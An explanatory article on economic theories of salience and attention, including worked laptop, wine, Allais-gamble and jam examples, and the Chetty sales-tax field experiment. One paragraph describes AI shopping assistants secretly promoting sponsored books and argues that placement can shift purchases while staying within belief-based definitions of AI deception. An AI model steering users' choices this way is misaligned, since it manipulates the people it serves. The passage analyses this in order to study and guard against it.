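# How changes in salience and attention alter choices without altering beliefs

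## What does it mean to change a choice without changing a belief?

People sometimes choose differently because their attention has shifted to a different fact, even though they have learned nothing new and want the same things as before. A shopper who knows what a printer and its ink cost may still buy the cheap model when the shelf label shows the printer's price in large type, and the expensive one when the label shows the cost per page. Psychologists and economists study such cases under the headings of salience and attention. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2025), in *The Economics of Attention*, give attention a growing role in economic analysis, largely because it can explain behaviour that violates the classical theory of choice.

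That classical theory has two ingredients, belief and value. A belief is the probability a person gives to a fact about the world or about an option, and researchers usually measure it by asking her. Value is how much she cares about an attribute such as battery life or price. In the Bayesian model, which is standard in economics, she updates her beliefs by the rules of probability and then takes the option with the highest expected value. This assumes that everything she knows counts in full. *Behavioral Inattention* (Gabaix, 2017) shows how strange this assumption is with the example of someone choosing wine for dinner, who thinks about price and quality but not her future income or the interest rate. A third ingredient is therefore attention, which is how fully an attribute she knows about enters her evaluation when she chooses.

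People who arrange a choice for someone else can rarely control that person's attention directly, but they can change the order, emphasis, wording and layout of the choice while holding the options and available facts fixed. Economists call this presentation a frame. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, write a choice problem as a pair, a set A of alternatives and a frame f, where f is anything the chooser can observe that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives but still affects her choice. Their examples are the order of names on a ballot, the option an online shop marks as the default, and a picture of a casino table on the front page of a holiday catalogue. They caution that information relevant to the merits of the options is not a frame. The casino picture could be such information if a reader takes it as evidence that the hotel has a casino.

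### Four routes to a different choice

New information changes a choice by changing a belief, as when a cyclist hears a forecast of rain and takes the bus. A choice can also change because the person's preferences change, as when a friend takes her to enough concerts that she comes to like jazz and starts buying the records. It can also change because the available options or their prices change. If the city doubles its parking charge, a driver may take the train even though no one has persuaded her of anything.

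A shift in attention can change a choice while leaving beliefs the same. *Salience* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2022) gives the example of a buyer who test-drives a convertible on a sunny day and buys it without thinking about driving it in snow. He still believes that winter will come. The sun has made one attribute of the car salient, which means that the attribute draws his attention through contrast, surprise or prominence, whatever his goals.

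Real messages often combine several of these routes. In another of Bordalo and colleagues' examples, a salesman truthfully tells a customer that smartphones can break, then sells him overpriced insurance. The customer may have learned something about phones, but the salesman has also drawn his attention to breakage at the till, and that may influence him much more than the fact warrants.

### The attention-weighted valuation

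A formula keeps the routes apart. It comes from Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, who used it to design an experiment in which he fixed the money value of every attribute in advance. A person's perceived value of an option, u, is

u = Σₖ vₖ [θₖ âₖ + (1 − θₖ) āₖ]

The sum runs over the option's attributes, indexed by k. The value vₖ is what one unit of attribute k is worth to her, which is negative for things she would rather have less of, such as price. The believed level âₖ is how much of the attribute she thinks the option has. The attention weight θₖ, from 0 to 1, is how much that belief counts in her evaluation. The default value āₖ replaces the belief to the extent that she does not attend to the attribute. Apart from some random noise, she chooses the option with the highest u.

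When every θₖ equals 1, the defaults drop out and the formula reduces to the standard model. When θₖ is 0, her belief about attribute k has no effect on her choice, however accurate or firmly held it is.

The default determines how inattention affects a choice. Gabaix, who uses a more general form of the same weighting, describes it as the value that comes to mind with no thinking. It may be the attribute's usual level, so that an inattentive shopper assumes a good costs its average price of $10.85. It may also be something cruder, such as $10, or it may be zero, in which case the shopper leaves the attribute out entirely. Conlon's evidence favours a default near zero, at least for the abstract goods in his experiment.

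Attention here means the weight something gets in a decision, which can differ from where a person is looking. Gabaix describes a bored student who watches all 80 minutes of a lecture and takes in very little. Conlon describes the opposite case, in which a pedestrian doesn't consciously think about an uneven pavement but adjusts her gait to it, so by his definition she attends to it fully.

Giving a fact little weight is also easy to confuse with never having come across it. In November 1997 the New York Times reported on page A28 that a drug patented by the company EntreMed might cure a type of cancer, and the share price rose by 28 percent. In May 1998 the paper ran an almost identical article on its front page, and the shares returned 330 percent in a day. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) retell the story in *Persuasion* and point out that the second article contained no new hard information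 and that several interpretations are possible. One is that many investors had missed the first article, so the second was news to them and changed what they believed. The formula describes a stricter case, in which the person already has the belief but gives it less than its full weight.

### Two laptops

Bordalo and colleagues illustrate their theory with a consumer choosing between two laptops, M and O. M is more expensive and has a more attractive design, but its high maintenance costs are easy to overlook. In a version with invented figures, the buyer knows that M's quality is worth $900 to her, its price is $700, and its upkeep over the years she will own it is $150. She also knows that the corresponding figures for O are $600, $500 and $20.

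With full attention, M is worth 900 − 700 − 150 = 50 to her and O is worth 600 − 500 − 20 = 80, so she buys O. Suppose the shop then displays M's design in the window and mentions upkeep only in the small print, so that her attention weight on upkeep falls to 0.5, with a default value of zero. She now counts M's upkeep as 75 and O's as 10, so she values M at 125 and O at 90, and buys M.

The buyer can make this mistake without forgetting about upkeep. If she gives upkeep an attention weight of θ, M is worth 200 − 150θ and O is worth 100 − 20θ, so M is ahead whenever 130θ < 100, or θ is below 10/13 (about 0.77). A buyer who gives upkeep three quarters of its proper weight therefore picks M, which is the wrong laptop by her own standards. If someone asked her what each laptop costs to maintain, she would still correctly answer $150 for M and $20 for O.

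The other three routes can produce exactly the same pair of valuations.

| Route | What changes | M | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting point) | Nothing | 50 | 80 |
| New information | She comes to believe that upkeep is $75 for M and $10 for O | 125 | 90 |
| Changed preferences | She comes to mind a dollar of upkeep half as much as a dollar of price | 125 | 90 |
| Changed options or prices | The shop offers to pay half the upkeep on either machine | 125 | 90 |
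| Changed attention | Her attention weight on upkeep falls to 0.5 | 125 | 90 |

An observer who sees only that she bought M cannot tell which of these happened. Conlon proves a general version of this point. The ratio of demand's reactions to two attributes is the product of three ratios, which compare how much people value each attribute, how far their beliefs track changes in it, and how much attention they give it. An observer cannot work out the three ratios separately from purchases alone.

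Asking about upkeep would identify the buyer who has new information, because she would say $75. It would not distinguish changed attention from changed preferences, since the buyer would report the true costs in both cases. A reminder might distinguish them, because a buyer who had merely stopped thinking about upkeep should go back to O when a friend mentions it, whereas one who had stopped caring about it should still choose M. This makes beliefs awkward to measure, since a question about upkeep just before the purchase is itself a reminder.

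A default value that is the same for both laptops doesn't affect which one she prefers, but it does affect whether she buys either. Suppose her default is a typical upkeep of $85 instead of zero. At a weight of 0.5, M is then worth 82.5 and O 47.5. Both values have dropped by 42.5, so M still leads by 35. Now suppose she could also keep her old computer, which is worth 100 to her. She would keep it at full attention or with the $85 default, but with a default of zero she buys M. Neglecting a cost makes the whole category of goods look better than it is. Inattention would do no harm only if her default for each laptop happened to equal that laptop's actual upkeep.

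The number 0.5 is also ambiguous in another way. It can describe one buyer who counts only half the upkeep, or a crowd in which half the buyers forget upkeep and the other half count it in full. Bordalo and colleagues' treatment of hidden costs is closer to the second case, because they give each unseen attribute a probability that the consumer recalls it. The average valuations are 125 and 90 in both cases. But if every buyer halves the cost, all of them buy M, and if half of them forget it, only that half buys M while the rest buy O. An average attention weight is therefore not enough to predict how many people will choose differently when the presentation changes.

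### Attention among the models of persuasion

DellaVigna and Gentzkow reviewed field evidence on attempts to persuade consumers, voters, donors and investors. They counted only messages as persuasion, excluding payments and coercion, and sorted models of how messages work into two families. In belief-based models, a message changes behaviour by changing what the receiver believes. The receiver may be an ideal Bayesian, or may have a poor memory or count the same report twice. In preference-based models, a message changes behaviour independently of beliefs, for example because advertising directly affects how much someone enjoys a product.

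If a message works by changing beliefs, it should have the most effect on the people who know least. DellaVigna and Gentzkow cite a study of television advertising for a new yogurt that fits this prediction, though it was not an experiment. One extra commercial a week had the same effect on households new to the brand as a 10-cent price cut. On households that had bought it before, the effect was a fifth of the size and statistically indistinguishable from zero. If a message works by changing preferences, content that conveys no information should also have an effect, and there is evidence that it does. A South African lender randomly varied the letters it sent to customers. Adding a picture of an attractive woman raised the take-up of loans about as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by two percentage points. Showing one example loan instead of several had an effect of similar size,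 which looks less like a change in tastes than a change in what the reader notices.

Attention fits neither family well. Strictly by the definition, it belongs with preferences, because behaviour changes while beliefs do not. But the laptop buyer's values didn't change either, since a dollar of upkeep was worth a dollar to her throughout. DellaVigna and Gentzkow acknowledge that framing, salience and attention blur their distinction, because features of a message that carry no information may still affect how people form beliefs. The formula separates these influences more clearly, with one term for beliefs, one for values and one for attention.

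Whether a choice changes through beliefs or through attention matters for welfare. DellaVigna and Gentzkow note that in a simple belief-based model with rational receivers, persuasive communication cannot leave the receivers worse off. But the laptop buyer ends up with a machine worth 50 to her instead of one worth 80, even though nobody has told her anything false.

This matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems increasingly decide what people see first. In an experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi and colleagues, 2026), people shopped for an eBook from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. For one group, a search page moved the sponsored books up the results, and for another, a chat assistant placed them first in its row of products. Such placement requires no claim about any book, whereas definitions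 of AI deception tend to depend on beliefs. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) applies the term to behaviour that induces false beliefs and serves the system's objectives. A formal definition by Ward and colleagues, which *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) sets out, requires that the target accept something false. A developer could build on such definitions to offer a belief guarantee, a proved or tested limit on how far a system's outputs may move a person's beliefs from some reference. A system that only reordered a list might stay within that limit while changing what people buy. A choice guarantee would limit how far the choices themselves move. What counts as a change in belief also depends on how one finds out what a person believes. Ward and colleagues infer belief from behaviour, so that accepting a proposition means acting as though it were certain. By that test,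 the buyer who half-ignores upkeep comes close to holding a false belief about it, even though she would give the right figure if asked.

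## How do models of salience and limited attention produce the effect?

The attention-weighted formula takes the weights as given. It can describe a buyer who counts only half of a laptop's upkeep, but it can't explain why she counts half, or why a different display would make her count all of it. Economists have built several theories to explain the weights. These theories differ on what attracts her attention, and two of them predict opposite effects from the same change to the set of options.

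Psychologists distinguish attention that follows a person's goals from attention that a stimulus captures. Someone hunting for her car keys in a messy drawer directs her attention to the keys and ignores everything else. At a cocktail party, a red jacket among black tuxedos catches her attention as she reaches for a drink, whether or not she cares about jackets. Bordalo and colleagues, who use both examples in their 2022 review, point out that standard economic models include only the first kind. These models treat attention either as unlimited or as a scarce resource that people direct to where it is most useful. Bordalo and colleagues' theory concerns the second kind. Noticing a barking dog without meaning to helps people survive, but a striking feature may matter little to the decision at hand.

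The three sources of salience are contrast, surprise and prominence. Contrast is difference from the surroundings, as when one laptop costs twice as much as the one next to it. Surprise is difference from what the person remembers, as when a traveller who usually pays $1 for a bottle of water sees it priced at $4 in an airport. Prominence depends on how and where something appears, so a price in large type is prominent whether it is high or low.

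### From contrast to weights

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, give contrast a mathematical form for ordinary goods. They compare each attribute of a good with the average of that attribute across all the goods on offer. A salience function σ then measures how much the attribute stands out, and it must have two properties. Under ordering, salience rises as the attribute moves further from the average. Under diminishing sensitivity, salience falls when the attribute and the average both rise by the same amount, in the way that a lamp makes less difference in a bright room than in a dark one. A simple function with both properties is

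σ(a, ā) = |a − ā| / (a + ā)

where a is the good's own level of the attribute and ā is the average level.

Their opening example is a choice between two red wines, a French syrah and an Australian shiraz, by someone who thinks the syrah is about 50 percent better. In a shop the bottles cost $20 and $10. In a restaurant they cost $60 and $50. Suppose she values the syrah at $30 and the shiraz at $20, and will buy one of them in either place. The syrah is then worth $10 more to her and costs $10 more in both places, so with full attention she would be indifferent in both.

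In the shop, the average price is $15 and the average quality is $25. The syrah's price has a salience of 5/35, or 0.14, and its quality has a salience of 5/55, or 0.09, so price stands out. In the restaurant, the average price is $55, and the salience of the syrah's price drops to 5/115, or 0.04. The salience of its quality is still 0.09, so quality now stands out. The same switch happens for the shiraz.

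A parameter δ, between 0 and 1, turns this ranking into weights. The more salient attribute gets a weight of 2/(1 + δ) and the less salient one gets 2δ/(1 + δ). If δ is 1, both weights are 1 and she is the standard economic consumer. If δ is 0.7, they are about 1.18 and 0.82. In the shop she counts the extra $10 of quality as $8.24 and the extra $10 of price as $11.76, so she buys the shiraz. In the restaurant these values are reversed, so she orders the syrah.

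Salience can increase an attribute's weight as well as reduce it. The weight of 1.18 counts an attribute for more than its full value, which Conlon's formula does not allow. The wine example doesn't isolate a change in attention, because the restaurant also changed the prices. Gambles can isolate it better, because the experimenter can tell the chooser every payoff and probability, leaving nothing to find out.

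### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described pairs of gambles on which most people contradict themselves. In the version that the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky used, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Most take the certain $2,400. They then choose between a 34 percent chance of $2,400 and a 33 percent chance of $2,500, with nothing otherwise. Most choose the chance of $2,500.

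The second pair comes from removing a 66 percent chance of $2,400 from both options in the first. In expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, a chance of a payoff that both options share can't affect which is better. A person who prefers the safer option in one pair should therefore prefer the safer option in the other.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2010), in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, explain the switch through attention. They start by listing the states of the world, which are the combinations of payoffs that the two options can produce. Each state has a salience,

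σ(x, y) = |x − y| / (|x| + |y| + c)

where x and y are the two payoffs and c is a small positive constant. The chooser ranks the states by salience, multiplies the probability of each state by δ raised to the power of its rank, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. She then takes the option with the higher expected value under these decision weights.

We can work out which option wins without the rescaling by multiplying the payoff difference in each state by the state's probability and by a further factor of δ for each step down the ranking, then adding the results. The calculations here use δ = 0.7 and c = 0.1, which Bordalo and colleagues found consistent with their experiments on attitudes to risk, though they don't offer these values as a formal calibration. The calculations also assume that every dollar is worth the same to the chooser. The first pair has three states.

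| Rank | Probability | Gamble pays | Sure option pays | Salience | Probability × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | $0 | $2,400 | 0.999958 | −24 |
| 2 | 0.33 | $2,500 | $2,400 | 0.020 | +33 |
| 3 | 0.66 | $2,400 | $2,400 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is −24 + 33δ. With full attention (δ = 1) it equals 9, the gamble's advantage in expected dollars. With δ at 0.7 it equals −0.9, so she takes the certain $2,400, because the prospect of getting nothing when she could have had $2,400 stands out far more than the prospect of an extra $100. The sum turns positive once δ passes 24/33, or about 0.73, so a slightly more attentive person would take the gamble.

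In the second pair, the chooser isn't told how the two gambles are related, and the theory assumes she treats them as independent, which gives four states.

| Rank | Probability | Riskier gamble pays | Safer gamble pays | Salience | Probability × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2178 | $2,500 | $0 | 0.999960 | +544.5 |
| 2 | 0.2278 | $0 | $2,400 | 0.999958 | −546.7 |
| 3 | 0.1122 | $2,500 | $2,400 | 0.020 | +11.2 |
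| 4 | 0.4422 | $0 | $0 | 0 | 0 |

Both gambles can now leave her with nothing, so the larger prize stands out. The sum becomes 544.5 − 546.7δ + 11.2δ². With full attention (δ = 1) it is again 9, but when δ is 0.7 it is about 167, and she takes the riskier gamble.

She weighs the 33 percent chance of $2,500 as if it were 47 percent and the 34 percent chance of $2,400 as if it were 37 percent. Bordalo and colleagues say explicitly that these decision weights are not subjective probabilities. She has the true probabilities in front of her and, if asked, could say that her chance of winning $2,500 is 33 percent.

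The theory also implies that describing the second pair differently should reverse the choice again. Suppose that a single draw settles both gambles. With probability 0.33 the riskier one pays $2,500 and the safer one $2,400, with probability 0.01 the riskier one pays nothing and the safer one $2,400, and with probability 0.66 neither pays anything. Each gamble on its own offers what it did before. But the most salient state in the previous table, in which the riskier gamble pays $2,500 and the safer one nothing, can no longer occur. The sum goes back to −24 + 33δ, and she picks the safer gamble. When Bordalo and colleagues put both pairs to people in this form, 80 percent chose the same way in both. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's own account of such choices, can't explain the change, because it assumes that people distort probabilities by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on how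 the two gambles are related.

A critic could object that the new description adds a fact, that one draw settles both gambles. This doesn't change the money a person can expect from either gamble, but it could matter to someone who dreads finding out that the gamble she rejected has paid off. Economists have built a theory of regret on that idea.

Another weakness is that the theory weights states by their salience rank. In the second pair, the top two states differ in salience by about two parts in a million, yet the lower one loses 30 percent of its weight. Without the constant c, they would tie. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that states of similar salience can end up with very different weights, and they suggest a smooth version in which the discount depends on the difference in salience. That version produces the same pattern of choices, but the second sum shrinks from about 167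 to about 6. The theory can therefore explain why people switch without using ranks, but its prediction of how strongly they prefer the riskier gamble depends on them.

Salience theory also predicts that people can rank the same options differently when they see them one at a time. Take a 45 percent chance of $6,000 and a 90 percent chance of $3,000, which both have an expected value of $2,700. With δ at 0.7, the theory predicts that a person who sees them side by side chooses the $3,000 gamble. But if she has to price each gamble separately, she compares it with having nothing, and the prize stands out. She prices the $6,000 gamble at about $3,230 and the other at about $2,780, so she puts a higher price on the gamble she would reject. Psychologists have known of such reversals since 1971, and many took them as evidence that pricing and choosing are different mental operations. Salience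 theory explains the reversals with a single operation, because the person compares each gamble with something different when she prices it than when she chooses.

### Surprise, and facts that must come to mind

To model surprise, Bordalo and colleagues replace the average across the options with a normal value that the person retrieves from memory. What the person retrieves is easy to influence. They describe a diner who is willing to buy a $60 bottle of wine in a restaurant until someone reminds her that it costs $30 in a shop. Retailers can exploit the same mechanism to encourage a purchase, by posting an inflated regular price that makes the sale price look surprisingly low.

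Prominence matters most when part of what the person knows is not in front of her. The 2022 review has an equation for this case. Written with the symbols of the earlier formula, the average perceived value of a good is

V = Σ(visible) wₖ vₖ aₖ + Σ(hidden) rₖ w̃ₖ vₖ nₖ

The first sum covers attributes that she can see or that an advertisement mentions. Each has a level aₖ, a value per unit vₖ, and a weight wₖ that depends on contrast and surprise. The second sum covers attributes that she would have to recall. She remembers attribute k with probability rₖ. If she remembers it, she uses its normal level from memory, nₖ, with a weight w̃ₖ that depends only on contrast, because an attribute she can't see can't surprise her. If she doesn't remember it, it adds zero to the sum. In Conlon's terms, a hidden attribute has an attention weight of about rₖ and a default value of zero.

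An advertisement that contains only true facts can affect this equation in three ways. It moves an attribute from the hidden sum to the visible one, so she no longer has to recall it. If the attribute's value is striking, the advertisement can also give it a weight above 1. And because memories compete, it can make her less likely to recall something else. Banks in Europe, for example, have sold complicated products to retail investors and prominently advertised the best-case return. A return well above the safe interest rate is surprising, and it draws attention away from fees and the risk of loss.

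An accurate reminder about sales tax can lead a shopper to a worse choice. Suppose a lamp is worth $50 to her and is priced at $44 plus $4 in tax, so she gains $2 by buying it. If she forgets the tax, she still buys the lamp and loses nothing by forgetting. Now the shop puts up a sign about the tax. If the sign only reminds her of the $4, she sees a gain of $2 and buys. But if $48 strikes her as surprisingly expensive and her weight on price rises to 1.1, the lamp seems to cost $52.80 and she leaves without it. Bordalo and colleagues call the first kind of shopper forgetful but otherwise rational, and the second a forgetful and salient thinker. Many economists measure how much a reminder helps people by how much it changes what they buy. That method works for the first kind of shopper, but for the second it can count a new mistake as an improvement.

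### Rival accounts of attention

In two other theories, the weight on an attribute depends on its range, the gap between its best and worst values among the options. In the focusing model of Kőszegi and Szeidl, a wider range attracts attention and so increases the weight. In the relative thinking model of Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein, a wider range reduces the weight because any given difference looks smaller against it.

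Focusing and relative thinking make opposite predictions about a well-known experiment with toasters. Given a good toaster at $20 and a somewhat better one at $30, most people choose the cheaper one. When the experimenter adds a third toaster that is only marginally better again but costs $50, people switch to the one at $30. The third toaster widens the gap between the lowest and highest price from $10 to $30. Under focusing, the wider range gives price more weight, which should make the $20 toaster more attractive. Under relative thinking, the extra $10 for the middle toaster seems small next to a range of $30, so people should switch to it, as they did. Salience theory also predicts the switch, but for a different reason. The average price rises from $25 to about $33, so the middle toaster's price no longer stands out and its quality can stand out instead.

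Other evidence doesn't settle the matter. In *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, Somerville (2022) varied the prices of high- and low-quality products in a laboratory and found choices consistent with relative thinking. In *Differences Attract*, Andersson, Ingebretsen Carlson and Wengström found that people became more likely to choose an option when additional options widened the spread on its strongest attribute, which supports focusing. Both theories could be right if people who face many attributes attend to those with the widest ranges, and then judge each difference relative to its range. For now, theory alone can't predict which way adding an extreme option to a menu will push people.

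Gabaix's sparsity model belongs with goal-driven attention, as does its close relative, rational inattention, in which people decide optimally what information to take in. A sparse thinker attends to an attribute to the extent that it is worth the mental effort. In the simplest version her attention weight is

θ = max(0, 1 − m/L)

where m is the cost of attending and L measures how much she stands to lose by ignoring the attribute. If L is twice m, the weight is 0.5. If L is smaller than m, the weight is exactly zero, which is why the wine buyer in his example leaves the interest rate out altogether. A bright colour or a striking comparison has no effect on such a person unless it changes how much effort the attribute takes or how much seems to depend on it. Hiding a fee three clicks away would work on her, because it raises m.

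The theories so far concern attributes of options that the person is already comparing. In models of consideration sets, such as those of Manzini and Mariotti and of Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, the person may not notice some options at all, and she picks the best of those she notices. Suppose that travellers always notice the second-best hotel on a booking site, but notice the best one 90 percent of the time when it is at the top of the list and 30 percent when it is on the second page. Moving the best hotel to the second page then cuts its share of bookings from 90 percent to 30 percent, although everybody who compares the two hotels judges them correctly.

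The traveller's beliefs are unaffected only if she already knew about the hotel and just didn't think of it. If she had never heard of it, leaving it off the list deprived her of information.

### Recognising what kind of problem it is

The newest theory adds a step before any weighing. In *A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2026) propose that a person first works out what kind of problem she is facing by matching it to kinds she has dealt with before. The match then determines what she attends to. They compare this to reading, where people read the same symbol, halfway between an A and an H, as an A in "CAT" and as an H in "THE".

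Their main example is a jar of jam. In a plain jar on a supermarket shelf it looks like a case of buying, and a person who is buying things watches the price. In a fancy jar on a wooden tasting board it reminds her of breakfast at home, which is a case of consuming, and then she thinks about the taste. Write q for what the jam is worth to her in dollars, p for its price, and α for the reduced attention that she gives to whichever attribute is not in focus. The jam's perceived value is

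αq − p if she sees the problem as buying

q − αp if she sees it as consuming

If the jam is worth $6 to her, costs $5, and α is 0.5, she values buying it at −$2 when it is on the shelf, so she doesn't buy it. On the tasting board, she values buying it at $3.50, so she does. Even if the jam were worth only $4 to her, she would value buying it there at $1.50 and would pay more than it is worth to her. Her tastes and information are the same in both places.

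Whether a customer views a product as something to buy or something to consume depends on the setting and on her past. Bordalo and colleagues place the setting on a scale from 0, for one just like a supermarket, to 1, for one just like her own kitchen. They score each view by multiplying its familiarity by its similarity to the present problem, and the customer takes the view with the higher score. In the simplest version of the model, a person equally familiar with both views switches from buying to consuming at 0.5. Someone whose familiarity with buying is 10 percent higher switches only at 0.85. The same tasting board may therefore change one customer's valuation but not another's. People who have been poor may keep watching prices after they become comfortable, because buying is the kind of problem they know best.

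What is prominent on the page competes with these habits. Prominence matters most when the person is unfamiliar with the kind of problem, and when a feature varies more among the options on display than it did in her experience. It can also change what kind of problem she thinks she is facing. The theory predicts that wording alone can affect choice. An experimenter can describe a gamble as a given chance of winning a sum, or can add "and nothing otherwise". The added words tell the reader nothing she couldn't work out, but the theory predicts that they make her more cautious, because they draw her attention to the chance of winning nothing.

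Bordalo and colleagues cite the car rental firm Avis's old slogan, "We are number two, we try harder", as a campaign that won customers by changing what they thought about, without giving them new facts. But a customer could also read the slogan as a claim about Avis's service, and if she believed it, her beliefs changed.

The mathematics of the 2026 theory also blurs the boundary between attention and belief. If a person attends only partly to how likely things are, her perceived probabilities move closer to equal. The theory raises each true probability to the power of her attention weight, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose that 1 jar in 100 is contaminated and she knows it. With full attention to the odds, she acts as if the risk were 1 percent. With an attention weight of 0.5 she acts as if it were about 9 percent, and with a weight of zero, 50 percent. News coverage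 that dwells on the illness can have this effect by shifting her attention from how rare a contaminated jar is to how bad one would be. Demand may then fall so far that even a large price cut can't revive it.

Bordalo and colleagues apply the same equation to the probabilities people report. In the gambler's fallacy, people who know that a coin is fair still judge six heads in a row less likely than a particular mixed sequence of heads and tails, although the two are equally likely. In this theory, the error occurs because people attend to the share of heads and neglect the fairness of the coin, so making the 50:50 odds more prominent should weaken it. Changing how a problem is presented can therefore alter the probabilities people report without giving them new information. In the 2010 theory, by contrast, decision weights are separate from beliefs.

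### What a designer could change

Each theory identifies a different quantity that someone laying out a screen could try to move.

| Theory | What sets the attention | What the designer could move |
|---|---|---|
| Salience through contrast | Distance from the other options | Which options people see side by side, and whether payoffs line up state by state |
| Salience through surprise | Distance from remembered values | The comparison that comes to mind, such as a regular price |
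| Salience through prominence | Visibility, and the chance of recalling what is hidden | What is on the screen and what is behind a link |
| Focusing | The range of an attribute; wider means more weight | The spread of the options that people compare |
| Relative thinking | The range of an attribute; wider means less weight | The same spread, with the opposite result |
| Sparsity | What is at stake, against the effort of attending | The number of steps it takes to find and understand a fact |
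| Consideration sets | Whether the person notices the option at all | Position in a list, and the length of the list |
| Categorisation | The kind of problem the person takes it to be | Setting, pictures, labels and wording |

Adding a $50 toaster changes the options themselves, so it is not a frame. Under focusing and relative thinking, the weights depend only on the values in the set, so a designer who can't add or remove options has little influence over them. That limit holds when there are few enough options to compare, such as two toasters on a table. On a site with four hundred hotels, nobody compares them all, and whoever sorts the list largely decides which five a traveller looks at together. The sorting then affects the range she perceives and the averages against which prices stand out, even though every hotel remains available and every price is correct.

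## How do experimenters know that beliefs stayed the same?

A message that draws attention to a fact usually also conveys information, so a change in choice could come from either. Suppose a supermarket puts up a sign giving the sugar content of a yogurt, and sales fall. Some of the shoppers who stopped buying it already knew the figure but had been ignoring it, while others learned it from the sign. Still others knew the figure but took the sign as evidence that sugar was worse than they had thought. Only the first group changed their choice without changing a belief, and the shop's sales data can't separate them from the other two.

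*Attention, Information, and Persuasion* (2024), an earlier version of Conlon's paper, has a similar example. A message about the current inflation rate may lead even people who already knew the rate to revise their views on how much inflation matters, how the government will respond, or what the sender considers important. Conlon concludes that such explanations are typically impossible to rule out outside the laboratory.

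The attention-weighted formula splits the effect of a message into two parts. If primes mark the values after the message, the change in an option's perceived value is

u′ − u = Σₖ vₖ [θₖ′ (âₖ′ − âₖ) + (θₖ′ − θₖ)(âₖ − āₖ)]

The first term in the brackets is the effect of changed beliefs, and the second is the effect of changed attention. To isolate the effect of attention, an experimenter has to make sure the first term is zero. One way is to tell everyone all the relevant facts, so that nobody has anything left to learn. Another is to survey people separately about what they know. A third is to give people information they already have.

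One way to keep beliefs the same is to state every fact, as Bordalo and colleagues did in their experiments on the Allais gambles. But someone who skims past a 1 percent chance of winning nothing has no belief about it, so a layout that makes her notice it changes her beliefs too. The method also works only when there are few facts to state, as with a gamble, because an experimenter can't list everything a shopper might think about a product like shampoo.

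### Tax on the price tag

Most American shops leave sales tax off the shelf price and add it at the till. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, tested whether shoppers take the tax into account. For three weeks in early 2006, they added tags to about 750 cosmetics, deodorants and hair accessories in a Californian supermarket where the tax was 7.375 percent. Each tag repeated the shelf price and gave the total with tax. The tags used the shop's own font so that customers wouldn't think the price had gone up.

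Weekly sales in the tagged categories fell by an average of 1.30 items, while sales of other toiletries in the same aisles rose by 0.84. In two similar shops without the tags, sales of the same two groups of products changed by almost the same amount. Chetty and colleagues estimated that the tags reduced sales by 2.2 items a week from a base of 29, or 7.6 percent.

They used this figure to estimate an attention weight. A 1 percent rise in the price of these goods normally cut sales by about 1.59 percent. If shoppers had been ignoring the tax completely, seeing it should have cut sales by 1.59 × 7.375, or 11.7 percent. The actual drop was 65 percent of that, which implies that shoppers normally gave the tax a weight of about 0.35.

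This estimate comes from a single shop. Chetty and colleagues ran their analysis on thousands of placebo combinations of shops, weeks and products, and about 7 percent of these showed a drop in quantity at least as large. They also admit that the 750 new tags may have discouraged some customers from shopping in the aisle for reasons unrelated to tax.

They therefore also studied beer, using American state records from 1970 to 2003. The posted price of beer includes excise tax but not sales tax. On average across their estimates, a 1 percent price increase from excise tax cut consumption by 0.84 percent, while the same increase from sales tax cut it by 0.03 percent. The difference persisted when they measured changes over three years, so drinkers probably weren't just slow to hear about new sales taxes.

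Neither result shows whether people didn't know about the tax or didn't think about it. Chetty and colleagues therefore surveyed 91 customers on their way into the supermarket in August 2006. Three quarters of them gave the tax rate to within half a percentage point. When asked which of eight products were taxed, the median customer got seven right, and the most common mistakes involved Coca-Cola and cookies. The sales data also suggest that shoppers learned little from the tags. If they had just learned that toiletries are taxed, they should also have bought less of the untagged toothpaste nearby, and kept buying less of the tagged products after the tags were removed. But sales of the neighbouring products did not change significantly, and demand for the tagged ones then recovered.

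A separate survey like this can limit how much of an effect ignorance explains. If shoppers gave the tax a weight of 0.35 only because some of them didn't know about it, about two thirds would have had to be unaware of it, and far fewer of the survey's respondents were. But the survey can't show what the people who bought less deodorant in March believed while they stood at the shelf. The respondents were other customers, surveyed five months later in exchange for sweets and soft drinks. Many said they didn't think about taxes while shopping and were reluctant to answer, so the researchers asked for their best guess. Some may have worked out their answers only because they were asked.

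The result also depends on which belief one asks about. Before the experiment, Chetty and colleagues showed a class of undergraduates a photograph of the shelves and asked how much two products would cost in total at the register. With the ordinary tags, 18 percent came within 25 cents of the right answer, compared with 75 percent with the new tags. The most common answer with the ordinary tags left out the tax. If a belief is what a person reports when asked, the tags probably did not change shoppers' beliefs about the tax but corrected their beliefs about what they would pay. Someone can know the price and the tax rate and still be wrong about the total because she hasn't added the tax.

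### Telling people what they already know

Conlon avoided most of these difficulties by inventing the goods. In December 2022, he asked 590 Americans to choose 80 times between two options. They knew that one of their choices, picked at random, would determine their bonus. Option A was a sum of money, averaging 40 cents, plus a lottery that paid $1 or $2 if five virtual dice added up to 12 or less. Option B had six parts: pennies, nickels, dimes and three coloured boxes. Each box was worth 0, 10 or 20 cents depending on its colour. Participants had ranked the colours by how much they liked them at the start, and the colours they liked best were worth the most, which made the values easy to remember.

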